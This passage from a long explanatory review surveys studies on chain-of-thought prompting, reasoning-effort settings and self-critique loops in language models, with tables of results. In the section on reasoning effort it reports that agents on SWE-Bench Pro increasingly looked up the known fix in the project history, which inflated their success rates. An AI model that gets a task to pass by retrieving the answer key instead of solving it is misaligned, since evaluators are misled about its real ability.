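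Unlike PaLM, most current models write out reasoning steps without being asked. A comparison "with and without chain of thought" can therefore answer any of three questions, depending on what the model does in the "without" condition.

| Question | Comparison that answers it |
|---|---|
| Does written reasoning help? | Answers with steps against answers with no steps |
| Does the prompt cause the reasoning? | A prompt that requests steps against the plain question |
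| Does more reasoning help? | Long against short reasoning, or high against low effort |

### Where written steps help

The broadest evidence comes from *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), in which Sprague, Yin and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences. They found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers on the same model and dataset, giving 1,218 comparisons. Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8 percent with it and 56.1 percent without it.

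Sprague and colleagues call a problem "symbolic" if it has a natural and widely accepted formal version. Calculating 12 × 4 is symbolic, but working out where on a river one could hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day is not.

They also ran their own tests on 20 datasets with 14 models, using prompts without worked examples. The averages over the models follow the same pattern:

| Type of task | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Change in points |
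|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | +27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | +10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | +4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% | +2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | +0.9 |

Even the gain on knowledge questions comes largely from those that involve calculation. MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, covers subjects from history to physics. Sprague and colleagues separated out the questions where an equals sign appeared in either the question or the model's response. These accounted for as much as 95 percent of the total gain on MMLU, and on the rest, direct answers were almost as accurate as step-by-step ones. This test is less useful for deciding in advance when to request steps, since it depends partly on the model's response.

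To find out what the steps contribute, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. The model first turned a mathematics problem into a Python program. In one condition it then answered directly from the program, in another it worked through the program step by step, and in a third an interpreter ran the program. On many datasets, most of the gain came from working through the plan rather than from having one. The interpreter did better still in most settings. These results fit the theory that written steps allow more serial computation. They also mean that a developer with a calculation-heavy task should compare chain of thought with a tool as well as with a direct answer.

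The effect differs greatly between models, which the averages don't show. On one task, assigning people to jobs based on a story, step-by-step reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 63.2 to 80.4 percent but lowered Qwen 2 72B's from 66.8 to 58.0. Sprague and colleagues also point out that a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of computation, for example by combining several direct answers.

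*A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models* (Hebenstreit et al., 2024) reports an older experiment, run between February and April 2023, that included a self-critique prompt. The researchers tried ten prompts on six models and 198 questions about commonsense, science and medicine. They scored agreement with the correct answers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4 scored 0.71 with the plain question, 0.80 with "Let's think step by step" and 0.76 with an instruction to answer, critique the answer and reconsider. Averaged over all six models, the three scores were 0.49, 0.51 and 0.49. The confidence intervals overlap, so the ranking is uncertain, but the self-critique prompt showed no advantage over step-by-step reasoning.

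### Average accuracy and consistency

Most of these tests ran each question once. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a Wharton School report, ran each question 25 times per condition. It tested five non-reasoning models and three reasoning models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. One prompt told the model to answer directly without any explanation or thinking, and another told it to think step by step. A third gave neither instruction and also dropped the answer format that the other two required.

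The table shows the change from the direct prompt to the step-by-step prompt, in points. Meincke and colleagues report the largest and smallest gains but no exact average for two of the models, so only a range is known for those two.

| Model | Average accuracy | Share of questions right in all 25 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | +13.5 | Significant fall |
| Sonnet 3.5 | +11.7 | +10.1 |
| GPT-4o | Between +4.4 and +11.7 | No significant change |
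| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Between +4.4 and +11.7 | −17.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +4.4 (not significant) | Significant fall |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | +3.1 | No significant change |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | +2.9 | No significant change |
| Gemini Flash 2.5 (reasoning) | −3.3 | −13.1 |

All five ordinary models had a higher average with written steps, but for three of them, the number of questions answered correctly in every run fell. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that without steps a model always gets 50 of 100 questions right and gets each of the other 50 right one time in five, for an average of 60 percent. With steps, it gets each easy question right 98 percent of the time and each hard one half the time, so its average rises to 74 percent. But the probability of getting an easy question right 25 times in a row is now 0.98²⁵, or about 0.60. The number of questions it gets right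 every time therefore falls from 50 to about 30, since practically none of the hard ones qualify.

A plausible cause of the loss of consistency is that a chain of thought contains many sampled tokens, any of which can make the answer wrong, whereas a direct answer contains very few. Someone who asks a question once should prefer the higher average. Consistency matters more to a company that sends the same kind of easy request thousands of times a day. It could use self-consistency to remove most of the occasional errors.

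The step-by-step prompt made ordinary models take 35 to 600 percent longer to respond, which added 5 to 15 seconds. Reasoning models took 20 to 80 percent longer, which added 10 to 20 seconds, and their average accuracy rose or fell by about three points. o4-mini gained 5.6 points on the share of questions it got right in a majority of runs, while Gemini Flash 2.5 lost 7.1 points on the share it got right in at least 90 percent of runs.

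### Whether the request causes the reasoning

The gains for ordinary models were measured against a prompt that forbade any explanation. When given no instruction, most models wrote some reasoning anyway, and Meincke and colleagues found that asking such models for step-by-step reasoning had little effect. A developer whose prompt doesn't tell the model to answer directly is therefore unlikely to see a gain of 12 or 13 points from adding this request.

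The direct condition is also hard to enforce on a reasoning model. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that such models may ignore an instruction to answer directly and reason anyway. In the tests of o3-mini and o4-mini, the models may therefore have reasoned a lot in both conditions.

Worked examples can even make a model perform worse. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models from 2024 on GSM8K. Each model received the problem alone, the problem with "Let's think step by step", or the problem with one to 16 randomly chosen solutions from the GSM8K training set.

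| Model | Problem only | "Let's think step by step" | Best result with dataset solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B, trained for mathematics | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

Llama still needed the request for step-by-step reasoning. On a problem about mixing two drinks, it answered "16 liters" before working through the steps, so they couldn't inform that answer. It reached the correct answer of 15 halfway through, then returned to 16. Mathstral wrote its steps first without being asked, and its score fell by almost ten points with other people's solutions. The paper's text gives Qwen's highest score with dataset solutions as 83.4 percent, but its results include a score of 87.6, which reduces the loss from five points to one.

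Pushkin and colleagues suggest that examples guide a model but also distract it, because it has to adapt to their style and format. The models did better with examples they had written themselves in response to the step-by-step sentence, reaching 85.5, 91.6 and 84.4 percent. The format alone can also make a score misleading. With a single dataset solution in the prompt, Qwen scored 3.0 percent when a simple program looked for the final answer in the dataset's format, and 86.9 percent when the model extracted the answer from the same responses. These tests cover one benchmark and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the exact trade-off may differ for other benchmarks and models.

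Some newer models do worse when a prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. In *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026), GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini consistently wrote worse code with a chain-of-thought prompt than without one. The paper suggests that the request duplicates planning the models already do internally, but these models don't expose the data needed to check this. *Omanic* (2026) breaks questions that need several facts into four steps and reports accuracy on each. With a chain-of-thought prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell on all four steps, from 75.6 to 56.3 percent on the last. The newer Gemini 3 Flash stayed within about 1.5 points of its accuracy without the prompt on every step. On whole questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower on one measure and higher on two others, so whether the prompt helped this model depends on how the answers are scored.

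### Length and content

Wrong answers often come with long reasoning. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a study in which incorrect responses used 225 percent more tokens, and other work in which accuracy rises with length up to a point and then falls. Models write more when a problem is hard, and they make more mistakes on hard problems at any length, so these findings don't show that long reasoning causes mistakes.

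Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, removed much of this confounding by comparing short and long responses that followed the same plan. They sampled each of 25 models many times on the same question and paired a short response with one at least 1.5 times as long, using a language model to judge whether the plans matched. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the longer responses from 13 independently trained reasoning models were 0.5 points less accurate, which is practically no difference. For one small Qwen model, the raw correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25, but it disappeared once the plan was the same.

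Longer responses did help a few models. A family of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs) gained 1.9 points on MATH-500, and Mistral 7B gained 7.9 on GSM8K. Wang and Reid had a model label the additional text without being told which response was right. Elaboration and restatement were no more common when the longer response was right than when the shorter one was. Among the DeepSeek models, text that checked a result or tried it out was more common when the longer response was right.

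In a second experiment, researchers rewrote reasoning to be shorter or longer while keeping its content, and hid the numbers so that the model couldn't copy the answer. Longer versions typically helped by one to four points, while filler of the same length didn't help. The results depend heavily on which model acts as the judge, though. When a different model decided which plans matched in the first experiment, the result for non-reasoning models went from +0.4 to −2.4 points. The evidence that filler doesn't help is stronger than the evidence for any exact effect of length.

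### Reasoning-effort settings

Many providers now let users choose how much a model reasons, typically from "none" or "low" to "max". Changing this setting is a cleaner test than changing the prompt, because the question stays the same. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*. The table shows results for four of them on GPQA Diamond and on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition for school students. "Highest" is the top setting tested.

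| Model | AIME: none | AIME: low | AIME: highest | GPQA: none | GPQA: low | GPQA: highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.3% | 96.7% | 99.7% | 82.4% | 91.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3% | 89.7% | 97.0% | 72.6% | 86.1% | 89.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.7% | 72.3% | 97.3% | 81.8% | 78.8% | 90.0% |
| Inkling | 25.7% | 77.7% | 94.3% | 67.4% | 65.3% | 87.9% |

For the two GPT models, going from no reasoning to a little made a far larger difference than all later increases combined. Claude Sonnet 5 did better with reasoning set to "none" than to "low", which may be because a model can still work through a problem in its visible answer when hidden reasoning is switched off.

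Higher effort raised most average scores, but models also failed some questions they had solved at lower effort. When Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, went from low to medium effort on GPQA, it gained 21 questions and lost five. On Terminal-Bench, where agents carry out tasks on a command line, GPT-5.6 Sol gained five tasks and lost eight between its two highest settings. If each of those 13 changes were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would occur 58 percent of the time. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once, and a check with four runs on another benchmark found such reversals at about the rate expected from chance. The reversals show that a user can't count on keeping every earlier success, but they don't show that more reasoning caused the losses.

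Some gains at higher reasoning effort come from agents looking up the answer more often. In SWE-Bench Pro, agents fix real software, and the original test environment contained the project's history, including the fix. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the fix on 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and 75 percent at the highest, while its success rate rose from 61.4 to 77.3 percent. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the success rate was 59.1 percent at both settings. The test had only 44 tasks, so it could have missed a real gain of several points.

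On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest reasoning effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Turning reasoning off wasn't always cheapest. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna needed 21.5 calls per agent task instead of 5.4 and cost 4.6 times as much as at low effort. Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest setting and retrying at the highest only if the result fails an outside check. On Terminal-Bench, this raised Kimi K3's success rate from 73.0 percent at maximum effort to 84.3 percent and cut the cost by 30.5 percent. Part of the improvement must come from the second attempt and the outside check, which the maximum-effort runs didn't have.

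In other recent tests, too, the benefit of more reasoning effort depended on the model. In *CaveBench* (2026), models interpret images of physical apparatus in six steps. On the same 200 questions, going from low to high effort raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 59.5 to 74.0 percent and lowered a Gemini model's from 15.5 to 8.0 percent. The paper suggests that more effort can lead a model to focus on details that it then misreads. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models improved steeply with effort on physics tasks, while Qwen3.8 reasoned at length and still scored low.

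More reasoning effort can also make a model accurate without making it robust. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on logic problems in two equivalent forms. Going from no reasoning to low effort raised accuracy on the original form by 20.6 points. On the largest problems, the model scored 64.5 percent on the original form and 53 percent on the equivalent one at low effort. At high effort it scored 94 and 65 percent, so the gap grew from 11.5 to 29 points.

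### Tasks on which written reasoning lowers accuracy

Step-by-step reasoning is probably least useful on tasks where the model's immediate answer is already good. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters, such as recognising palindromes. Qwen3.6-27B did better with its thinking mode off, and Gemma4-31B did equally well either way on four tasks where it was already close to perfect. The paper's explanation is that reasoning adds variation in format, which can only do harm when the model has almost no room to improve.

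Step-by-step reasoning has mixed effects on social judgments. *PerSo* (2026) tests models on what people in persuasive conversations believe, feel and intend. Thinking lowered accuracy on beliefs by 1.5 to 2.5 points in three sizes of Qwen-3.5, and on intentions by 7.25 points in the middle size. The paper suggests that beliefs tend to be stated openly, so there's little to work out, whereas emotions depend on subtler cues that reasoning may help to interpret. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped with questions that require social context but hurt on some trick questions about wording and everyday physics, where models reasoned their way from a correct first answer to a wrong one.

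*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that long reasoning correlated with failure on theory-of-mind tasks, which ask what a character knows or believes, and that limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the failures. Models also tended to start from the answer options and look for a justification, so requiring them to reason first and match the options afterwards helped too.

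Such losses don't always appear. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) compared the thinking and non-thinking modes of Qwen3 models on simple questions and found little evidence that thinking significantly harmed most types of answer, though it made users wait longer. It also found that the non-thinking mode was worse at numerical answers than the previous generation of Qwen models, which had no thinking mode. Training a model to switch between modes may have weakened its direct answers. If so, comparing the two modes of such a model overstates what reasoning adds.

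## Before-and-after experiments on self-critique

In many experiments on self-critique, researchers score a model's first answer, have the model revise it, and then score the revision. Scores rose by more than 30 points in some experiments and fell by more than 30 points in others. Much of this difference comes from how researchers designed the experiments, particularly who decides when to stop revising and what the model is asked to check in its critique.

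### The results of 2023

The early experiments used models that developers have since replaced, so their figures don't describe current models. Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine on seven tasks with three OpenAI models, and scores rose by about 20 points on average. GPT-4's dialogue score rose from 25.4 to 74.6 percent, but these are the shares of head-to-head comparisons won by the original and revised responses. Judges preferred the revised response about three times out of four, which isn't comparable with a 49-point gain in accuracy.

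On mathematics, none of the three models gained more than 0.2 points. ChatGPT's critique was "everything looks good" for 94 percent of the problems, although about 25 percent of its answers were wrong, so at least three quarters of the wrong answers must have received that critique. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

Huang and colleagues found that several reported gains on reasoning tasks depended on access to the correct answers. In those experiments, revision stopped as soon as the model gave the right answer, so it could never change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues reproduced this set-up and then removed the correct answers, so the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. They used GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require several facts),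 with at most two rounds of revision.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping at the correct answer | Revised twice without correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
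| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

The gain on CommonSenseQA would be unimpressive even if the stopping rule were realistic. Each question has five options, so a program that picked a new option at random whenever its last one was marked wrong would fix half of the errors in two rounds (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3). This would raise accuracy from 75.8 to 87.9 percent. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7 percent with its critiques.

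A weak first prompt can also inflate the gains from self-critique. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write a text that included up to 30 given concepts, and the critique prompt explained this more fully than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues reran the task with the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the fuller instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before revision and 75.1 after.

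The instruction to find problems can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one, as it did with Terry's yogurt costs. When asked where you can find a snake in tall grass, GPT-3.5 correctly chose "field", but when told to find problems with its answer, it pointed out that snakes also live in forests and switched to "tropical forest". Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* to show the effect of a leading prompt. They instead asked the model to verify whether its response was the most appropriate answer, and set its temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to zero.

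With these changes, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.92 to 76.00 percent when it gave its verdict before its reasons, and to 76.49 percent when it gave its reasons first. On 1,221 questions, those gains amount to one and seven more right answers, too few to show that self-critique is useful. Wording and temperature therefore explain most of the 34-point loss, but setting the temperature to zero doesn't prevent such losses by itself. Huang and colleagues tested Llama-2, an open model from Meta, at zero temperature with three critique prompts, and one round of revision lowered its accuracy on CommonSenseQA from 64.0 percent to between 24.0 and 37.5 percent.

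Liu and colleagues also tested first answers written without a chain of thought. When the critique gave its reasons before its verdict, accuracy rose from 75.35 to 75.92 percent, the same as with a chain of thought and no critique. When the verdict came first, accuracy fell to 74.77 percent. In this experiment, the critique may have helped only because it made the model write out its reasoning.

### What a fair test requires

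According to the survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, an experiment shows that a model can correct itself only if it starts from the best answer the model can give with the information available during revision. A system that uses a search engine only to revise fails this condition, because it could have searched before answering. A system that revises with a code interpreter can meet it, because there is nothing to run until the model has written a program.

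The survey identifies the critique as the bottleneck, except in tasks that suit self-correction unusually well, such as those whose answers consist of separate parts. If the answer is a list, for example, the model can check each item with a separate question, which may be much easier than judging the whole list. The survey mainly covers work up to May 2024, so later experiments can test whether self-critique is generally more useful when checking is easy.

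### Tasks grouped by how easily answers can be checked

In June 2026, Stav and colleagues reported an experiment designed around this question. They tested Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemini Pro (in two versions, depending on the task). The tasks included satisfiability problems, whose answers are easy to check. BBEH and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions, require more reasoning, although many BBEH answers can also be checked. The word games Wordle, Hangman and Codenames often allow several plausible moves, so a second look mainly gives the model a chance to reconsider its strategy.

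The model answered each question and then revised its answer, writing a critique first for BBEH and HLE but not for satisfiability or the word games. All runs used a temperature of zero. For tasks with answers marked right or wrong, Stav and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares only the number of wrong answers that became right with the number of right answers that became wrong. For the word games, they compared scores with and without revision using paired t-tests and Wilcoxon signed-rank tests.

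| Task | Models that improved, out of 5 | Significant improvements | Largest improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | 5 | 5 | Mistral Large, 34.6% to 65.0% |
| BBEH, open answers | 5 | 5 | DeepSeek V3.1, 35.3% to 47.0% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 3 | 2 | Gemini Flash Lite, 42.0% to 47.8% |
| HLE, multiple choice | 5 | 2 | Gemini Flash Lite, 16.5% to 23.5% |
| Wordle | 4 | 2 | Gemini Flash Lite, 0.088 to 0.275 |
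| Hangman | 5 | 1 | DeepSeek V3.1, 42.5 to 51.7 |
| Codenames | 4 | 2 | Gemini Pro, 1.890 to 2.068 |

Scores rose in 31 of the 35 combinations of model and task, and 19 of these improvements were significant. With all models pooled, the improvement was significant on every task. On satisfiability, revision removed an average of 66 percent of the initial errors. These results are much better than those of 2023, and the loop had no access to correct answers.

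On HLE, however, the gains may have little to do with recognising errors. The four models other than Gemini Pro changed 52 to 77 percent of their right answers to wrong ones (the damage rate, calculated from the published transitions). But right answers made up only 9.5 to 16.5 percent of the total, so correcting 10 to 19 percent of the wrong ones was enough for a net gain. A model that simply guessed again could produce a similar pattern.

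To examine the role of checking more directly, Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate BBEH's sub-tasks for verifiability and reasoning intensity. They then compared the ratings with each sub-task's average gain across the five models. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.65 for verifiability and 0.54 for reasoning intensity, both statistically significant. Sub-tasks rated low on both, such as recommending a movie, tended to have negligible or negative gains.

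These correlations are useful for deciding where to try self-critique, but they apply only to the sub-tasks of one benchmark and depend on the judgement of two language models. Stav and colleagues call them indicative rather than definitive. For individual models, they were significant only about half the time.

There is less evidence on small models. *Enhancing Reasoning Accuracy in Large Language Models During Inference Time*, published in March 2026, had a smaller non-reasoning model critique and revise its answers to questions from science, mathematics and other fields. Reported accuracy rose from 47.2 to 50.6 percent. The paper doesn't identify the model or give the number of questions, and another model graded the answers, so the result is weak evidence for even a small gain.

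### Why planning results changed

Planning should suit self-critique because a model can check a plan one action at a time. In Blocksworld, a standard test, the model has to plan how a hand will rearrange stacks of blocks. Every action has preconditions. For example, the hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block.

In October 2023, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati had GPT-4 write and check its own plans for 100 Blocksworld problems, with a limit of 15 rounds (*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*). With self-critique, its success rate rose from 40 to 55 percent, though they note that the extra attempts may explain part of the gain. With VAL, an outside program that checks plans against the rules, it reached 88 percent, so the self-critique result was negative only by comparison with a perfect checker.

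*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) extended the test to three other tasks. In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours points so that no two connected points share a colour. Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules as Blocksworld but misleading names for the actions.

| GPT-4 | First answer | After self-critique | With an outside checker | Right answers it rejected | Wrong answers it approved |
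|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 95.8% | 6.5% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 97.1% | 0.5% |

In this loop, the model replaces an answer only if its critique rejects it, so a mistaken critique can either leave an error in place or lead the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. The second problem explains the collapse on graph colouring, where GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 right answers. It rarely approved wrong answers, but this didn't help because it rejected almost everything.

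On graph colouring, the content of the critique made little difference when the outside program did the checking. GPT-4's success rate was 38 percent when the program reported only that the answer was wrong, and 37 percent when it also identified the first error. The rate was 40 percent when GPT-4 received no feedback but made 15 fresh attempts, from which the program selected a correct one if there was one. On Blocksworld, identifying the first error raised the success rate from 60 to 87 percent.

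*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, December 2025) reported much larger gains without outside feedback. Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks rose from 49.8 to 85.5 percent. When the model wrote five critiques of each plan and followed the majority verdict, the rate reached 89.3 percent, close to the 91.5 percent it achieved with VAL. On Mystery Blocksworld, a single critique per round raised the rate from 22.3 to 35.2 percent.

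In the critique prompt, Bohnet and colleagues told the model to look up each action's preconditions, check whether they were met, and write down the state after the action. To see which instructions mattered, they removed them one after another and tested the prompt on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks.

| Contents of the critique prompt | First plan | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, three-step procedure, request to verify each action | 55.7% | 79.5% |
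| Three-step procedure, request to verify each action | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| Request to verify each action | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| Request to verify the plan with a chain of thought | 56.1% | 57.5% |

Almost the entire gain disappeared with only the general request. The three-step procedure is in effect a detailed chain of thought for the critique. GPT-4's critique prompt in the 2023 experiment already included the rules but did not specify the form of the feedback. The improvement therefore more likely came from the instructions for checking than from access to the rules.

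They probably aren't the only cause. Bohnet and colleagues also gave the planner 16 worked examples instead of one, wrote the problems in a formal planning language, and used newer models. GPT-4o started at 42.8 percent, close to GPT-4's 40, and reached 64.2 percent. Its gain of 21 points is larger than GPT-4's 15 but well below Gemini's 36. A smaller open model, Gemma 2 27B, didn't improve on Blocksworld at all. The experiment shows that a good critique prompt can work, but because the models it tested date from 2024, it doesn't show how much such a prompt would add to a current reasoning model. A before-and-after comparison also doesn't show whether the extra calls, about six per problem without voting, would have achieved more if used for sampling.

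### How intrinsic self-correction fails

**Approving wrong answers** was the most frequent error in the critiques in Bohnet and colleagues' experiment, even with their detailed prompt. In the experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues, GPT-4 approved 38 of the 45 final plans that were wrong, or 84 percent. In the later test by Stechly and colleagues, it approved only 18.6 percent of wrong Blocksworld plans. Much of this difference probably arises because the critique loop stops as soon as the model approves a plan, so the wrong plans left at the end are mostly ones it approved. If a model approves 18.6 percent of wrong plans independently each time, it has an 87 percent chance of approving a wrong plan within ten rounds on a problem it can never solve. Adding rounds therefore gives the model more chances to approve a wrong plan as well as to find a right one.

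A model can abandon a right answer because of a leading prompt or a tempting alternative, as in the snake question, or because its verdict doesn't follow from its own check. Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 expressions from the Game of 24 that did equal 24. It calculated their value correctly 81.6 percent of the time but called only 79.1 percent of them correct, so it sometimes rejected an expression after correctly calculating that it equaled 24.

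When a task has no single right answer, a model may replace good choices just because the prompt lets it revise. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Stav and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99 percent of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. They mark statistical significance only for improvements, so it's unclear whether this drop could be due to chance. They recommend treating such a high revision rate as a warning sign. Developers can monitor the rate without knowing any correct answers, so it is one of the few checks on self-critique that still work after deployment.

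It's hard to show that a model is biased towards its own answers, because a model that prefers its own answer may simply be right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers to separate the two. Models still sometimes preferred their own wrong answers, particularly on tasks they were bad at, but did so less when they reasoned at length before judging. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds that a model may choose its own wrong answer because the question is hard to judge. It therefore proposes measuring how often the same judge prefers an equally poor answer from a similar model, and counting only the excess over that rate as self-preference.

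In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) kept the text the same and changed its place in the conversation. Models wrote patches for real software problems and rated their correctness from 0 to 10. In the baseline, the patch was in a user's message in a new conversation. In the other conditions, the patch was in the model's own previous turn, or the model wrote and rated it in the same response. Tests determined which patches worked.

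AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, was 0.99 in the new conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in the previous turn and 0.89 when it was in the same response. Ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, which is the worst pattern for a self-critique loop because it needs to catch the failing ones. Telling the model outright that it had written the patch didn't by itself cause the bias, and a larger reasoning budget didn't consistently reduce it.

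**Overlooking errors it would catch in another's text.** Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response. For example, the text might state that 1 + 1 is 3. The "blind spot" compares how often the model still reaches the right answer in each case:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own response ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message).

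A model that recovers from 80 percent of errors in the user's message but from only 20 percent of the same errors in its own response would have a blind spot of 75 percent. Across 14 open non-reasoning models, the average blind spot was 64.5 percent. The models were evidently able to correct many of the errors they left in place. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. It raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy in non-reasoning mode from 11.7 to 86.8 percent, slightly above the model's 84.3 percent in reasoning mode. Reasoning models had small or even negative blind spots, which Tsui attributes partly to examples of correction in their training data.

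Tsui inserted the errors behind the 64.5 percent average, so it doesn't estimate how often models miss errors in practice. A separate test used errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When these errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. This is a lower bound on the share they could have caught, but it also suggests that models don't recognise many natural errors no matter where they appear.

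The test also differs from a self-critique loop because nobody asked the model to check anything. In the main condition, it continued its own response. A developer who wants to reduce both this blind spot and self-attribution bias can send the draft to the model in a new conversation, as a proposed solution in the user's message. The fresh context removes one source of bias but doesn't give the model a method for checking. Bohnet and colleagues formatted their critique prompt this way, but so did Valmeekam and colleagues, whose GPT-4 still approved most of the wrong final plans.

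## Experiments that compare methods at equal cost

A self-critique loop with three rounds makes seven model calls. If its final answer is better than its first, the critiques may have helped, but the extra computation may also explain the improvement, since a majority vote among seven independent attempts would usually beat a single attempt too. A developer with a budget for seven calls needs to know which way of using them produces the most correct answers. Equal-cost experiments therefore compare each method with a baseline that uses the same number of tokens or costs the same amount of money.

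This argument goes back to *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024), which tested seven strategies, mainly with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and allowed each up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Self-consistency matched or beat most of the more elaborate strategies, including Reflexion and multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read each other's answers and revise their own. Debate did worse as the budget grew, probably because the copies' answers became more alike with each round, whereas independent samples stayed diverse.

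Reflexion beat self-consistency by a wide margin when the evaluator had the correct answers. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, it did only slightly better than with random verdicts. GPT-4 accepted 99.2 percent of its right answers on GSM8K but rejected only 15.6 percent of its wrong ones, and only 2.9 percent of its wrong ones on HotpotQA. GPT-4 gave these verdicts in one word, but letting it reason first produced only one more correct verdict in a test of 160 answers.

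Tree of Thoughts was an exception. In this method, the model proposes several next steps, evaluates them and continues only with the best. At equal cost on the Game of 24, it clearly beat self-consistency with GPT-4 but fell well short of it with GPT-3.5. Replacing the model's evaluations with random ones sharply reduced accuracy, so the evaluations did contribute. The cheaper GPT-3.5 could also do the evaluating. GPT-4 solved 76 percent of 100 puzzles for $159.87 when it evaluated its own steps, and 72 percent for $33.53 when GPT-3.5 evaluated them.

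Wang, Jain and colleagues used only 100 questions per dataset and gave no confidence intervals, so a difference of several points in their results could be due to chance.

### Small models with every generated token counted

In July 2026, Mirzaei repeated the comparison with a statistical test for each result. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters answered 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500.

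Mirzaei first sampled 16 chains of thought per question and drew random subsets from them to calculate how accurate a vote of each size would be. This produced a curve of accuracy against tokens. The next step was to measure how many tokens each method actually generated and to read off the accuracy of voting at the same cost. For Self-Refine with the 7B model on MATH-500, the comparison looks like this:

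| Method | Accuracy | Tokens generated per question |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 66.7% | 543 |
| Self-Refine, three rounds | 66.7% | 2,627 |
| Self-consistency at the same cost | 73.0% | 2,627 |

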